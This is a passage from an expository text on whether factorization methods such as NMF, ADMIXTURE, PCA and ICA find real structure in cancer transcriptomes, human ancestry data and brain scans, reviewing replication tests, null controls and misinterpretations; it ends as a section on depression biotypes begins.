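In *Comprehensive Cross-Population Analysis of High-Grade Serous Ovarian Cancer*, Way, Rudd and colleagues (2016) analyzed 1,561 tumors from five datasets without removing the ones that were hard to classify. They divided each dataset separately into two, three or four clusters, using both NMF and the standard method k-means. For every cluster, they calculated how strongly each of 10,930 genes differed between that cluster and the rest of the dataset, then correlated these profiles between datasets. The table gives the range of correlations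 between corresponding k-means clusters in four of the five datasets.

| | Two clusters | Three clusters | Four clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesenchymal-like | 0.62–0.81 | 0.77–0.85 | 0.77–0.85 |
| Proliferative-like | 0.62–0.81 | 0.80–0.90 | 0.83–0.89 |
| Third cluster | | 0.65–0.77 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Fourth cluster | | | 0.61–0.75 |

Way and colleagues concluded that the data support two or three subtypes but not four. The mesenchymal-like and proliferative-like clusters replicated well. The immunoreactive and differentiated clusters were more variable, and largely merged when the researchers set the number of clusters to three. When they shuffled each gene's values among the tumors, the correlations between datasets fell to nearly zero, so the clustering method alone did not produce the agreement. But this test is easy to pass because shuffling also destroys the normal correlations between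 genes.

The results for three clusters and four differ only in degree, since even the weakest match with four clusters, 0.51, was far above zero. The fifth dataset, with 185 tumors, matched the others poorly at every number of clusters. Way and colleagues suspected contaminated RNA or grading errors but could not establish why.

Way and colleagues also looked for the source of the original number of clusters, four. TCGA's own data and another team's data had given higher cophenetic correlations for two and three clusters than for four. The only published result in which four clusters scored higher than three was TCGA's reanalysis of an Australian dataset. That dataset included 18 borderline tumors, which are much less aggressive and have different gene activity. Way and colleagues reproduced the result with those tumors included, but it disappeared when they removed the tumors.

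The cophenetic correlation was highest at two subtypes in every dataset, but this is not good evidence for two, because John and colleagues found that it also tends to be highest at two when there are no clusters. Their own method gave five for the TCGA tumors. *CoINcIDE*, which introduced another way of matching clusters between datasets, found three, as did a later analysis of TCGA data. *Recent Advances in Integrative Multi-Omics Research in Breast and Ovarian Cancer* describes a study that clustered tumors by their proteins and found five groups, three of which largely agreed with TCGA's subtypes.

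Part of the disagreement may come from requiring each tumor to have one label. Way and colleagues cite a reanalysis in which more than 80% of the TCGA tumors could belong to more than one subtype. If so, several programs could be active to different degrees in most tumors, and the number of groups would depend on where each method sets the boundaries between them.

### Why an association with survival proves little

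Researchers often support a new program or subtype by showing that it predicts how long patients live. In 2011 Venet, Dumont and Detours tested this argument on breast cancer. They compared 47 published gene signatures, each associated with patients' outcomes, with random gene sets of the same size. Twenty-eight of the 47 did not predict outcome significantly better than the random sets. More than 90% of random sets with over 100 genes were significantly associated with outcome.

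Thousands of genes in a breast tumor vary with how fast its cells are dividing, and fast-growing tumors tend to be more dangerous. Almost any large set of genes will contain some of these genes. When Venet and colleagues adjusted the data for cell division, most of the associations with survival disappeared. A signature named after stem cells or wound healing could therefore predict survival without measuring either. Comparing a signature with random gene sets of the same size is more useful than testing whether it is associated with survival at all.

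Lautizi and colleagues ran a similar control on pancreatic cancer. They trained classifiers to predict a tumor's subtype from each of four published gene signatures, across nine datasets. Accuracy ranged from about 35% to 90%, but random gene sets did about as well. Many genes vary with the mixture of tissues in a sample, so good predictions don't show that the chosen genes have a special role. Studies also disagree about the prognosis for the exocrine-like subtype. Collisson and colleagues associated it with a good prognosis, but a later study that recovered almost the same three groups in other patients associated it with a bad one.

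### Consensus NMF for single cells

Many newer studies measure gene activity in individual cells, which avoids much of the confusion between tumor and normal tissue. In 2019 Kotliar and colleagues introduced consensus NMF for these data. Like SigProfiler, it pools the programs from many NMF runs and groups similar ones together. Before grouping, it discards programs that don't closely resemble any others. It then takes the median of each group and recalculates how active each resulting program is in every cell. A cell can have one program that reflects its type and another that reflects what it is doing, such as dividing, whereas the method of Brunet and colleagues assigns each sample to a single group.

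The consensus step tests only whether a program is stable across runs, because every run uses the same cells. A large number of cells also doesn't make up for a small number of patients. Ten thousand cells from five people can establish a program's shape precisely in those five but provide little evidence about whether other people have it.

In 2025 Kotliar and colleagues tested replication by applying the method separately to several collections of T cells, a type of immune cell. The collections contained about 1.7 million cells from some 700 people, spanning many tissues and several diseases. The team reported 46 reproducible programs. This is much stronger evidence than repeated runs on one dataset. Some of the programs could still reflect technical effects common to all the collections, because separating tissue into single cells can switch on stress genes.

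## Why can different population histories give the same ancestry chart?

The gene program behind the exocrine-like pancreatic subtype replicated well but was misnamed. Population geneticists risk a similar mistake when they call a factor an ancestral population. Their most popular software tools are STRUCTURE and ADMIXTURE. *Review of the Forensic Applicability of Biostatistical Methods for Inferring Ancestry* reports more than 30,000 citations for STRUCTURE alone. Both tools describe each genome as a mixture of ancestral populations, and researchers usually plot the result as a bar chart with one bar per person and one color per population.

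### Ancestry as a factor model

Each column of the data table is a person, and each row is a position in the genome where people differ. The entries count how many copies of one variant, or allele, the person carries there, which can be 0, 1 or 2. The analyst chooses the number of ancestral populations, K, which is the rank. A pattern lists the allele frequencies in one ancestral population, and the activities are the shares of a person's genome that come from each population. The shares cannot be negative, and they add up to 1. For one person at one position, the model predicts an allele frequency of

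p = q₁f₁ + q₂f₂ + … + q_K f_K

where the q's are the person's shares and the f's are the frequencies in the K populations. Since everyone has two copies of each position, the expected count is 2p. Suppose an allele has a frequency of 0.2 in one population and 0.6 in another. For someone with 70% of their ancestry from the first and 30% from the second, p is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32, and the expected count is 0.64.

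Engelhardt and Stephens (2010), in *Analysis of Population Structure*, showed that ancestry models, PCA and sparse factor analysis all approximate the same table as a product of two smaller ones, but under different constraints. PCA keeps its factors at right angles, while Engelhardt and Stephens's version of sparse factor analysis allows negative numbers but favors sparse activities.

On genomes from Africa, Europe and East Asia, ADMIXTURE and sparse factor analysis each found one factor per continental group and gave the same result from every random start. PCA's factors combined the groups, but its reconstruction of the table was essentially identical to theirs.

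The constraints matter more when populations blend into one another. Engelhardt and Stephens simulated populations spread evenly over a square, each exchanging migrants with its neighbors. ADMIXTURE needed four factors, which corresponded roughly to the corners, because ancestry shares that add up to 1 can only place people between the ancestral populations. An analyst who didn't know how the data were simulated might have reported four ancestral populations that never existed.

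### Three histories, one chart

The model works well for African Americans because West Africans and Europeans lived largely apart for tens of thousands of years before mixing in America within the last few hundred. STRUCTURE finds two ancestral populations and attributes an average of 18% of African Americans' ancestry to the European one. Lawson, van Dorp and Falush (2018), in *A tutorial on how not to over-interpret STRUCTURE and ADMIXTURE bar plots*, asked what happens when the true history is different.

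They simulated 13 populations under three histories, which differed in how a population called P2 arose:

- **Recent mixing.** P2 formed 15 generations ago from three other populations, with 50% of its ancestry from P1, 35% from P3 and 15% from P4.
- **A ghost population.** Half of P2's ancestry came from P1 and half from a population that nobody sampled, whose closest relative was P3.
- **A recent bottleneck.** P1 and P2 were a single population until 20 generations ago. P1 then shrank sharply, and P2 never mixed with P3 or P4.

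With K set to 11, ADMIXTURE produced almost the same chart for all three histories. A researcher who took the chart literally would conclude that P1 descends from a single ancestral population and that P2 is a recent mixture of P1, P3 and P4. That conclusion is correct for the first history and wrong for the other two. Researchers still read charts this way. *GENOVIS*, a 2026 paper on plotting software, describes mixed ancestry patterns as possible signs of historical gene flow or recent admixture.

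ADMIXTURE had no separate factor for the ghost population, so it modeled the ghost's contribution as a mixture of the ghost's sampled relatives. P3's share was larger than P4's only because P3 was more closely related to the ghost. In the bottleneck history, P1's allele frequencies had changed through genetic drift, the random change that is fastest in small populations. ADMIXTURE used one ancestral population to represent these altered frequencies. P2 shared some of P1's past but not its recent drift, so ADMIXTURE modeled P2 as a mixture of that ancestral population and P2's next closest relatives.

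Unlike the three-tumor example, where one table had several factorizations, this example has three different tables with nearly the same ancestry shares. Rerunning the program doesn't reveal the problem. In *Evaluation of Model Fit of Inferred Admixture Proportions*, Garcia-Erill and Albrechtsen (2019) filtered the same simulated genomes differently, ran ADMIXTURE again and got nearly identical charts. The shares are stable and are about the best description that 11 ancestral populations can give, but it is an error to treat them as a record of which populations mixed.

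When researchers analyze an ancient genome together with modern ones, ancestry programs typically describe it as a mixture of modern populations. Lawson and colleagues point out that this can happen even if the person lived before those populations had separated, and so could not have descended from a mixture of them.

### Comparing the fitted model with the genomes

Lawson and colleagues' remedy, badMIXTURE, uses information that the chart leaves out. For each stretch of a person's DNA, a program called CHROMOPAINTER finds the closest relative among the other people in the sample. The person's "palette" is the share of their genome that matches each population. If the chart describes a real mixing event, a mixed person's palette should be an average of the ancestral populations' palettes, weighted by the ancestry shares in the chart. badMIXTURE finds the ancestral palettes that fit best,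 uses them to predict each person's palette, and subtracts the prediction from the actual palette to get the residuals.

| | Recent mixing | Ghost population | Recent bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADMIXTURE's account of P2 | Mixture of P1, P3 and P4 | Mixture of P1, P3 and P4 | Mixture of P1, P3 and P4 |
| Residuals in P2 | No systematic pattern | More matches within P2 than predicted | More matches within P2 than predicted |
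| Estimated ancestral palettes | Less uniform | More uniform | Less uniform |

Recent mixing differs from the other two histories because it makes people in the mixed population, P2, less alike. At any position, someone from P2 has the same ancestral source as someone from P1 with probability 0.5, while two people from P2 have the same source with probability 0.5² + 0.35² + 0.15² = 0.395. In the other two histories, members of P2 share more ancestry with one another, so they match each other more often than the chart predicts.

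The ancestral palettes are needed to tell the ghost simulation from the bottleneck simulation, because the residuals alone cannot distinguish them. The palettes can be used this way because P1 went through a bottleneck in both of the other simulations but not in the ghost simulation. A history with both a ghost population and a bottleneck in P1 would probably be harder to identify.

Garcia-Erill and Albrechtsen developed a simpler check, evalAdmix, which needs only the original data and the program's output. It subtracts the expected count, 2p, from each person's actual count and correlates these residuals between pairs of people. Suppose the second population in the earlier example was a stand-in for an unsampled one, where the allele's frequency was 0.8. The true expected count is then 0.76 instead of 0.64, so the residuals of people with this mixture will average 0.12. At other positions,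 the stand-in's frequency will be too high and their residuals will average less than zero. The residuals of any two such people therefore tend to rise and fall together. If the model is correct, the residuals reflect only chance and are independent between people.

Each person's genome contributes to the estimated frequencies, so two people's residuals are slightly negatively correlated even when the model is right. The program corrects for this by leaving out one person's contribution when it calculates the other's residuals.

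Garcia-Erill and Albrechtsen tested the method on two simulated populations. One was 70% French and 30% Han Chinese, and the other was 70% French and 30% Zapotec, a Native American group that they left out of the sample. ADMIXTURE assigned both nearly the same proportions of French and Han ancestry, but only the second had correlated residuals. In Lawson and colleagues' simulations, the residuals within P2 were positively correlated in the ghost population and bottleneck scenarios and uncorrelated in the recent mixing scenario.

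Close relatives also have correlated residuals, even when the model is right, though usually only within the related pair. No general threshold marks a bad fit, because real populations never match the model exactly. *Evaluation of population structure inferred by principal component analysis* (van Waaij, Li and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to PCA, which can also give the same picture for different histories.

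A study's main claim can survive a poor fit. Basu and colleagues used ADMIXTURE to argue that the people of mainland India descend from four ancestral populations. Lawson and colleagues found large residuals in these data, but they were mostly specific to individual groups, which suggested recent drift within each group. After they corrected for this drift, four distinct ancestral palettes remained. However, the correction cast doubt on one detail of the ADMIXTURE results, which had shown the Paniya as the only unmixed representatives of the ancestral South Indian population. The Paniya's corrected palette contained less from groups with that ancestry than the palettes of two other groups did.

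### The Blacksmiths and Cultivators of the Ari

The bottleneck simulation was modeled on a dispute about the Ari people of Ethiopia. Ari Blacksmiths live on the edges of settlements and have limited contact with the Cultivators. Some anthropologists thought that the Blacksmiths descended from people who lived there before farmers arrived. Others thought that the two groups had the same origins and that the Blacksmiths became isolated because of their trade.

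Two genetic studies used ADMIXTURE and tentatively favored the first theory. Their charts showed the Blacksmiths almost entirely in one color, and the Cultivators in a mix of that color and several others. On a literal reading, the Cultivators had absorbed some of an older population that the Blacksmiths still represented.

van Dorp, Balding and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for a Common Origin of Blacksmiths and Cultivators*, showed that the second theory could produce the same chart. They simulated a split only 20 generations ago, followed by a bottleneck in the Blacksmiths. The simulated groups differed about as much as the real ones, with an F_ST (a measure of how far allele frequencies have diverged) of 0.025 compared with 0.023, and ADMIXTURE produced a similar chart.

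Van Dorp and colleagues then painted the genomes of 10 Ari Blacksmiths and 23 Ari Cultivators. When people could match members of their own group, a clustering program sorted all of them correctly by occupation. When they allowed matches only with non-Ari people, which removes most of the effect of recent drift, the program assigned the Ari to clusters at random, though it could still separate other Ethiopian groups.

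This is good evidence against a very old split. In simulations, the method detected splits at least 1,300 generations old, even when 90% of the Cultivators' ancestry came from the Blacksmiths, but it sometimes missed splits 1,000 generations old or younger. Van Dorp and colleagues therefore presented recent isolation as the simpler explanation and accepted that other histories could fit. Luca Pagani, who led the first of the two earlier studies, was a co-author.

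### How K and sampling change the clusters

Two studies of worldwide genetic variation show how much the chart depends on who is in the sample. With K set to 2, Rosenberg and colleagues, who had few Melanesians in their data, found Native Americans at one extreme. Friedlaender and colleagues added many Melanesians to a similar collection and found people from Papua New Guinea at one extreme, western Eurasians and Africans at the other, and East Asians as a mixture. The migration out of Africa left the strongest mark on human genetic variation, but neither analysis put the main division between Africans and everyone else, because sub-Saharan Africans made up too little of either sample.

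Friedlaender and colleagues also analyzed Melanesians with only East Asians and the French for comparison. STRUCTURE modeled the French as a mixture of East Asians and Melanesians at every K from 2 to 9, and gave them their own cluster only at K = 10. Friedlaender and colleagues were studying differences among Melanesians and did not claim that the French had this ancestry. Lawson and colleagues argue that bad sampling isn't the whole problem, because if a catastrophe had killed almost everyone outside Melanesia, the same sample would represent humanity fairly, but the French would still not be a mixture of East Asians and Melanesians.

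In simulations by Puechmaille, STRUCTURE tended to combine populations with small samples, even very different ones, and to split those with large samples, according to The Molecular Ecologist's *Finding hidden structure in uneven data* (2016). The usual advice is to keep sample sizes similar or to analyze a subset of the larger groups. Uneven samples can also distort the ancestry shares. *Sampling schemes and drift can bias admixture proportions inferred by structure* reports that this bias grows when the parental populations are similar or when genetic drift follows the mixing. Sampling matters less when groups are clearly distinct. When Engelhardt and Stephens removed half of the Africans from their three-continent data, ADMIXTURE's results hardly changed, while PCA's changed more.

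Choosing K carefully doesn't solve the problem, because even the best K is misleading when the model doesn't fit the data. Engelhardt and Stephens sampled five evenly spaced populations from a line of populations that exchanged migrants. Sparse factor analysis with two factors placed them along a gradient, and with five factors it placed them in five separate groups, both of which are reasonable descriptions.

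Residuals can at least show when K, the assumed number of ancestral populations, is too small. Garcia-Erill and Albrechtsen analyzed five populations from the 1000 Genomes Project, including people of Mexican ancestry in Los Angeles. At K = 3, the program substituted East Asian ancestry for Native American ancestry, and the residuals of people with Native American ancestry were correlated. At K = 4, Native American ancestry had its own cluster and those correlations disappeared. But raising K always reduces the average correlation, so this check cannot show when K is too large.

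### Maps that looked like migrations

PCA led to a similar mistake much earlier. Starting in 1978, Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues applied it to gene frequencies and mapped each component across a continent. They interpreted the gradients and waves on these maps as traces of particular migrations, such as the spread of early farmers into Europe.

In *Interpreting principal components analyses of spatial population genetic variation* (2008), Novembre and Stephens tested this reading by simulating populations in which no group ever expanded. The populations occupied a 31 × 31 grid, and neighbors exchanged migrants at the same constant rate everywhere. In all ten independent runs, the first principal component was a gradient and the second was a gradient at right angles to it. The third was typically shaped like a saddle and the fourth like a mound or a bowl. Cavalli-Sforza's maps contained similar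 shapes.

These shapes appear because genetic similarity declines with distance. If populations are evenly spaced along a line and their covariance depends only on how far apart they are, the principal components are approximately sine waves. The first rises from one end of the line to the other, the second separates the middle from the ends, and later ones have more peaks and troughs. On a grid, the components are two-dimensional versions of these waves. PCA can produce waves from neural recordings for much the same reason.

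Researchers would not have caught the error by testing for statistical significance or by replicating the result. When Novembre and Stephens simulated 50 individuals along a line, 12 components passed a standard significance test. Four of the ten runs on the grid had first components that sloped in the same direction, although their migration histories were independent.

The simulations show that local exchange alone can produce the shapes in the maps, so the maps are weak evidence for Cavalli-Sforza's migrations, though the migrations may still have happened. PCA is not a sparse method, but its maps raise the same problem of interpretation as the ancestry charts. In both cases, researchers inferred a specific history from a pattern that other histories could produce. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* describes a later method that adjusts the maps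 for the similarity between neighboring populations.

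## Are the brain networks found by component analysis properties of the brain or of the method?

Neuroscientists also turn components into maps. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the activity of neurons indirectly, by measuring changes in blood oxygen in tens of thousands of small blocks of tissue called voxels. When people lie in the scanner without a task, independent component analysis (ICA) of their scans repeatedly produces a similar set of maps. Researchers call these resting-state networks and have linked them to functions such as vision, movement and attention. The best known, the default mode network, is more active at rest than during most tasks.

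### How ICA divides a brain scan

The data table has a row for each voxel and a column for each time point. A pattern is a brain map, and its activity is a time course of the map's strength. Analysts usually look for independent maps rather than independent time courses, because detecting dependence takes many observations and a scan has far more voxels than time points. They first use PCA to reduce the data to the number of components they want. ICA then searches for the combinations of these components that give the most independent maps.

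If two maps are independent, their sizes determine how much they overlap. Suppose one network covers 15% of the brain and another covers 20%. If they are independent, a voxel in the first is as likely as any other voxel to be in the second, so exactly 20% of the first network, or 3% of the brain, must lie in both. Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009), in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, point out that there is no physical reason for brain networks to meet this condition. The usual defense was that small, separate networks nearly meet it. If each covers 2% of the brain, for example, independent networks would share only 0.04% of the brain, which is almost no overlap.

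### Independence or sparsity?

Daubechies and colleagues suspected that ICA worked on brain scans because it finds sparse maps, in which few voxels are active. To test this, they made pairs of artificial images, each 100 × 100 pixels with one active rectangle. Pixel values were random, with an average of 2 inside the rectangle and −1 outside. They mixed each pair in two different proportions, then ran Infomax and FastICA, the most widely used ICA programs for fMRI, to try to recover the originals.

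The rectangles covered 15% and 20% of the image and overlapped in 3% of it, so the images were independent. Both programs succeeded when the active pixels varied widely. When the active pixels varied less, both failed, and each recovered image contained a trace of the other rectangle. The researchers then moved one rectangle so that the two no longer overlapped, which made the images dependent, yet both programs now separated them. With small rectangles covering 4% and 5% of the image, the programs succeeded however much the rectangles overlapped.

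They also scanned three people who watched two flashing checkerboard wedges, each covering 120 degrees of a disk. At one setting the wedges overlapped by 40 degrees, which made them independent within the disk (40/120 = 120/360). Separate scans with one wedge at a time provided the correct maps. ICA recovered these maps about equally well whether or not the wedges were independent. It usually did better when the analysis included more of the brain, so that the active regions made up a smaller share of the map.

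Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, replied that the test images violated the assumptions of Infomax and FastICA. With their usual settings, these programs expect most values in a map to lie near a single peak, with a few far away. ICA must recover the whole image, including the background, and the values in images with medium and large rectangles had two peaks. These images also had near-zero excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. Excess kurtosis is zero for a Gaussian, the one shape that ICA cannot separate.

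Calhoun and colleagues repeated the simulation with independent images throughout. They added a very large rectangle that filled most of the image, and also tested a more flexible program, ICA-EBM. The table gives the separation error, which ranges from 0 (perfect) to 1. They counted any error below 0.1 as good.

| Active rectangle | Excess kurtosis of the two images | Infomax | FastICA | ICA-EBM |
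|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88 and 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26 and 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00 and 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64 and 5.64 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Infomax and FastICA did best on the images with the most active pixels, which contradicts the claim that they need few active pixels. However, Calhoun and colleagues note that sparsity depends on which value counts as zero, and that fMRI analysts usually subtract the mean first. After that step, most pixels in the image with the very large rectangle are near zero and a few background pixels are far from it. The image is sparse in this sense, so the two teams disagree partly about what "sparse" means.

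The reply shows that the failures in the original simulation came from the shape of the distributions, so they are not evidence that ICA in general prefers sparsity. ICA-EBM, which one of the reply's authors helped develop, separated the independent images in every case. The reply did not repeat the checkerboard experiment, which has a similar weakness. Including more inactive voxels makes a map sparser and gives its distribution heavier tails, so either could explain the improvement.

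A narrower version of the original claim still holds. The popular ICA programs can recover maps that are not independent, so their success is not evidence that brain networks are independent. Calhoun and colleagues accept that the programs can do this and add that specialists already knew it. The limited overlap between published networks may also be partly due to the kind of map these programs search for.

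ICA can also miss networks that overlap heavily. Daubechies and colleagues reanalyzed scans of people looking at eight kinds of image, including faces, houses and shoes, which activate overlapping parts of the visual cortex. ICA returned one component that followed all the images instead of one for each kind. They obtained separate maps only by joining the stretches of scan for a single kind of image. These maps let them identify what people had been looking at with 89% accuracy using the Infomax algorithm and 82% using FastICA, compared with 96% in the original study, which used the known timing of the images.

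Part of this information was in weakly active voxels. The usual cutoff for displaying a map would have removed more than 60% of the voxels outside the peaks, and accuracy fell sharply without them. The sharp borders of a network in a published figure may therefore come from the cutoff.

### Spikes and bumps

ICA can also produce components that don't correspond to any source. Its programs search for weighted sums of the recorded signals that are as far from Gaussian as possible. If there are almost as many signals as observations, a weighted sum can take nearly any shape, including a flat line with a single spike. Over 100 observations, such a spike has an excess kurtosis of about 95, compared with 5.64 for the most heavy-tailed images in the table. A program that maximizes kurtosis will therefore return the spike rather than a real source.

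*Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA* (Särelä and Vigário, 2003) showed that ICA can produce spurious spikes and bumps, both in artificial signals and in recordings of the brain's magnetic field. Spikes appear when there are too few observations or too much noise. If slow fluctuations dominate the data, ICA tends to produce smooth bumps instead, because neighboring observations are too similar for a weighted sum to isolate just one. Särelä and Vigário consider bumps the more serious problem and argue that the standard ICA model cannot solve it without further assumptions about the data.

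Sebek, Bortel and Sovka (2018) found in *Suppression of overlearning in independent component analysis* that ICA failed to separate muscle activity from brain activity in short electrical recordings with many channels. It did better when they divided each recording into several parts with fewer dimensions and analyzed each part separately.

A rule of thumb from Särelä and Vigário requires at least 5 × N² observations to estimate N components. *Coupling of Action-Perception Brain Networks during Musical Pulse Processing* applies it to scans with 25,047 voxels, which gives a limit of 70 components. A stricter rule requires at least 25 × N² observations, which would allow only about 31. Neither limit is guaranteed to be safe, and neighboring voxels are similar, so a scan contains fewer independent observations than voxels.

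An analyst can recognize these artifacts because they are almost zero everywhere except at a single moment in a time course, or at one bright voxel or smooth blob in a spatial map. A spike is suspect if it moves when the analyst uses another subset of the data, or disappears when the analyst keeps fewer dimensions. A cough or sudden head movement can also produce a spike, but that spike should be visible in the raw recording. Blobs in brain maps are easier to mistake for a discovery, because neuroscientists expect active regions to look like smooth blobs. An analyst can run ICA on noise that is as smooth as the real data to see how readily it produces such blobs when there is nothing to find.

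Null data can also come from the scanner. *Brains and phantoms* (Ylipaavalniemi, Mattila and colleagues, 2006) applied ICA to scans of a phantom, an object used to test scanners. Phantoms have no neural activity, so any structured component must come from the machine or the analysis.

### How networks split as the number of components rises

In 2010 Abou-Elseoud and colleagues analyzed resting scans from 55 people and varied the number of components from 10 to 200. With 10 components, the default mode network and the visual network each combined several sources that separated at higher numbers. The striatum, a structure deep in the brain, had its own component only at higher numbers. They recommended 20 or fewer components for an overview and about 70 for more detail. Above 100, the components became less repeatable.

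As with the immune factor in tumors, such a split can reveal real subdivisions. Brain regions may form groups within larger groups, and then both the coarse and fine maps would be accurate. But the number of networks reported, whether ten or seventy, mostly reflects the analyst's choice.

Component analysis sometimes splits one source into several by mistake. *Preserving subject variability in group fMRI analysis* describes a simulation with six true sources, one of which varied in location between people. A standard group version of ICA, set to find nine components, produced three extra maps that resembled the varying source and had time courses correlated with its own. A researcher could have mistaken these fragments for separate networks that communicate with one another. A related method, independent vector analysis, returned extra maps that looked like noise and were easier to reject.

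There is no agreed way to choose the number of components. *A Simple and Objective Method for Reproducible Resting State Network (RSN) Detection* explains that the standard statistical criteria are hard to apply because they require the components' distributions, which are unknown. *Identification of Homogeneous Subgroups from Resting-State fMRI Data* reports two estimates, which averaged about 72 and 77 components. The researchers then ran ICA 300 times at each of 18 component counts between 25 and 110, compared how consistent the runs were, and used 100 components.

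The PCA step can discard information about the sources even when it keeps as many components as there are sources. In a simulation with 29 sources, described in *Snowball ICA*, keeping 29 principal components discarded much of this information, some of which lay beyond the 1,250th component. According to *Independent Filter Analysis for Group Discrimination in fMRI*, a 2025 paper, group ICA with few components can lose the differences between groups of people before it identifies any networks.

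### Measuring stability with ICASSO

In 2004 Himberg, Hyvärinen and Esposito introduced ICASSO, which tests the stability of ICA components by repeating the analysis from new starting points, on resampled data, or both. It groups components from all the runs by their correlation, ignoring sign because ICA cannot determine it. A stable component forms a tight group with about one member from each run. Each group's score is the average similarity among its members minus their average similarity to all other components, so averages of 0.95 and 0.10 give a score of 0.85. The analyst then keeps the most central member of each group as the representative map.

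Researchers still use the method routinely. *Joint connectivity matrix independent component analysis*, for example, extracted 60 components and checked their stability over 20 runs. As with other stability tests, a high score does not rule out an artifact. The fused networks that Abou-Elseoud and colleagues found when they extracted few components could also score well.

*Robust Data Driven Model Order Estimation for Independent Component Analysis* chose the number of components by keeping the principal components that remained stable when the data were resampled. This worked better than four common criteria over a wide range of noise levels. ICA then repeatedly detected responses to touch on single digits under anesthesia, some only 0.4% above baseline. Because the researchers had applied the touch themselves, they could check the components against a known cause.

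### The networks that return

The main resting-state networks have passed much harder tests than repeated runs. In 2010 Zuo and colleagues compared scans of the same people taken less than 45 minutes apart and 5 to 16 months apart. Most of the networks were moderately to highly reliable over both intervals, and the exceptions were components that they attributed to physiology or the scanner.

Reliable maps could still reflect a person's blood vessels, which also stay in the same place. In 2009 Smith and colleagues addressed this by extracting 20 components from the resting scans of 36 people and another 20 from a database of published brain activations, which covered nearly 30,000 people performing tasks. Ten components from the resting scans clearly matched components from the database. Head movement or blood vessels would be unlikely to produce the same ten maps in both, since the database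 recorded where activity had changed during particular tasks.

Both analyses used ICA, so a shared bias could have affected the borders they found between networks. But researchers have also found some of the networks without ICA. In 1995, Biswal and colleagues correlated the resting signal from a patch of motor cortex with signals elsewhere in the brain, and found that motor areas on both sides fluctuated together. So there is good evidence that these groups of regions are active together, but their number and exact borders depend more on the method.

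### Why a map of weights is not a map of signal

Researchers also produce sparse brain maps by training a program to predict from brain scans what a person is seeing or doing. An L1 penalty sets most of the voxels' weights to zero. If several neighboring voxels carry the same signal, the program may keep one and drop the others, so a blank area on the map may carry as much information about what the person is seeing or doing as a marked one. In 2012 Rasmussen and colleagues found a trade-off between predicting accurately and obtaining the same map from different parts of the data. Choosing the penalty for accuracy alone could remove known parts of a brain network from the map.

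The weights that remain can also mislead, as Haufe and colleagues explained in 2014 with two channels. Suppose the first records a brain signal s plus unrelated noise d, while the second records only the noise:

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d

The best way to recover the signal is x₁ − x₂ = s, which gives the channels weights of 1 and −1. The second channel contains no signal, but its weight is just as large in size because the program uses it to cancel the noise. Haufe and colleagues call these weights a filter. They distinguish it from the pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel and is (1, 0) here. For a linear model, multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix of the data gives the pattern, apart from scale. Sparsity does not remove the problem, since a program that dropped the second channel would recover the signal less accurately.

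### Recent factorizations of the visual cortex

Two studies from late 2025 applied sparse factor models to the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people each viewed about 10,000 photographs during fMRI. *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks* (Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla, 2025) applied a Bayesian version of NMF to three visual pathways in four of these people. The method favors sparsity in both the maps and the responses to images. Components in one pathway responded to faces, places, bodies, text and food, while components in another responded to group interactions and hand actions.

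Marvi and colleagues kept only components whose responses were consistent between people, then compared the responses to 1,000 images with human ratings of those images. The correlation was 0.80 for faces but only 0.30 for scenes in the lateral pathway, so some labels are much better supported than others. Neuroscientists had also found areas selective for faces and places long before, using other methods. The newer components lack such earlier evidence, and the comparison with ratings was not a test of their labels on new images.

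In *BrainExplore*, Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger scale, factorizing each visual region in all eight people with PCA, NMF, ICA and sparse autoencoders. They used AI models to compare the images that most activated each pattern with about 1,300 concepts. Using only measured brain responses, the autoencoders' patterns matched an average of 104 concepts per person, individual voxels without factorization matched 42, and ICA's patterns matched 11. These counts favor methods that supply more patterns, because a concept is counted if even one pattern matches it.

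Wasserman and colleagues then added about 120,000 responses that another model had predicted from images. This raised the average to 219 concepts for the autoencoders and 207 for ICA. Predicted responses contain less noise, but they may also contain structure from the model that produced them. When the researchers kept the same patterns but scored them only on measured responses, the share of concepts matched by the autoencoders and ICA together fell from 21.5% to 9.8%. Some of this drop may be due to noisier scores from the smaller set of images.

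| Check | Bayesian NMF | BrainExplore |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | 50 runs combined, with unstable components removed | Several runs pooled, but the stability of components not measured |
| Number of components | Similar results from 10 to 30 | Four autoencoder sizes compared by the number of concepts matched |
| Other people | Consistency required across four people | Concepts compared across eight people |
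| Data with known factors | Simulated sparse factors recovered | Not reported |
| Null data | Not reported | Regions shuffled to test the overlap between people |
| Test of labels | Human ratings of the same images | AI labels on images held out from the matching |
| Second fMRI dataset | Not reported | Not reported |

The simulation for Bayesian NMF was an easy test because the noise was low and the factors were sparse, as the method assumes. In BrainExplore, sparse activities helped but were not essential. With the largest autoencoder, 18.2% of concepts had a match with no sparsity penalty, compared with 25.0% at the strongest penalty.

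BrainExplore's shuffling test shows why replication between people should be compared with chance. In the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces, the concepts found in any two people overlapped by 73% on average, but this was not significantly higher than when BrainExplore assigned regions to people at random. Only two of the nine regions passed this test for pairs of people, although six passed when all eight people had to share a concept.

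## What happened when brain-based subtypes of depression were tested again?

A diagnosis of depression requires at least five of nine symptoms. Several hundred combinations qualify, so many psychiatrists suspect that the diagnosis covers more than one disorder. *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression* (Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues, 2016) used brain scans to divide patients into four subtypes, or biotypes. Another team later applied the same procedure to different patients and concluded that it could produce equally impressive results from unrelated data.

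### How the original study found four subtypes

Drysdale and colleagues measured functional connectivity, meaning how closely the fMRI signals of two brain regions rise and fall together while a person rests. Comparing 258 regions gave 33,154 connectivity features for each patient. Clinicians had also rated each patient on 17 symptoms. The team looked for subtypes in 220 patients who were currently depressed and had not improved on at least two drugs:

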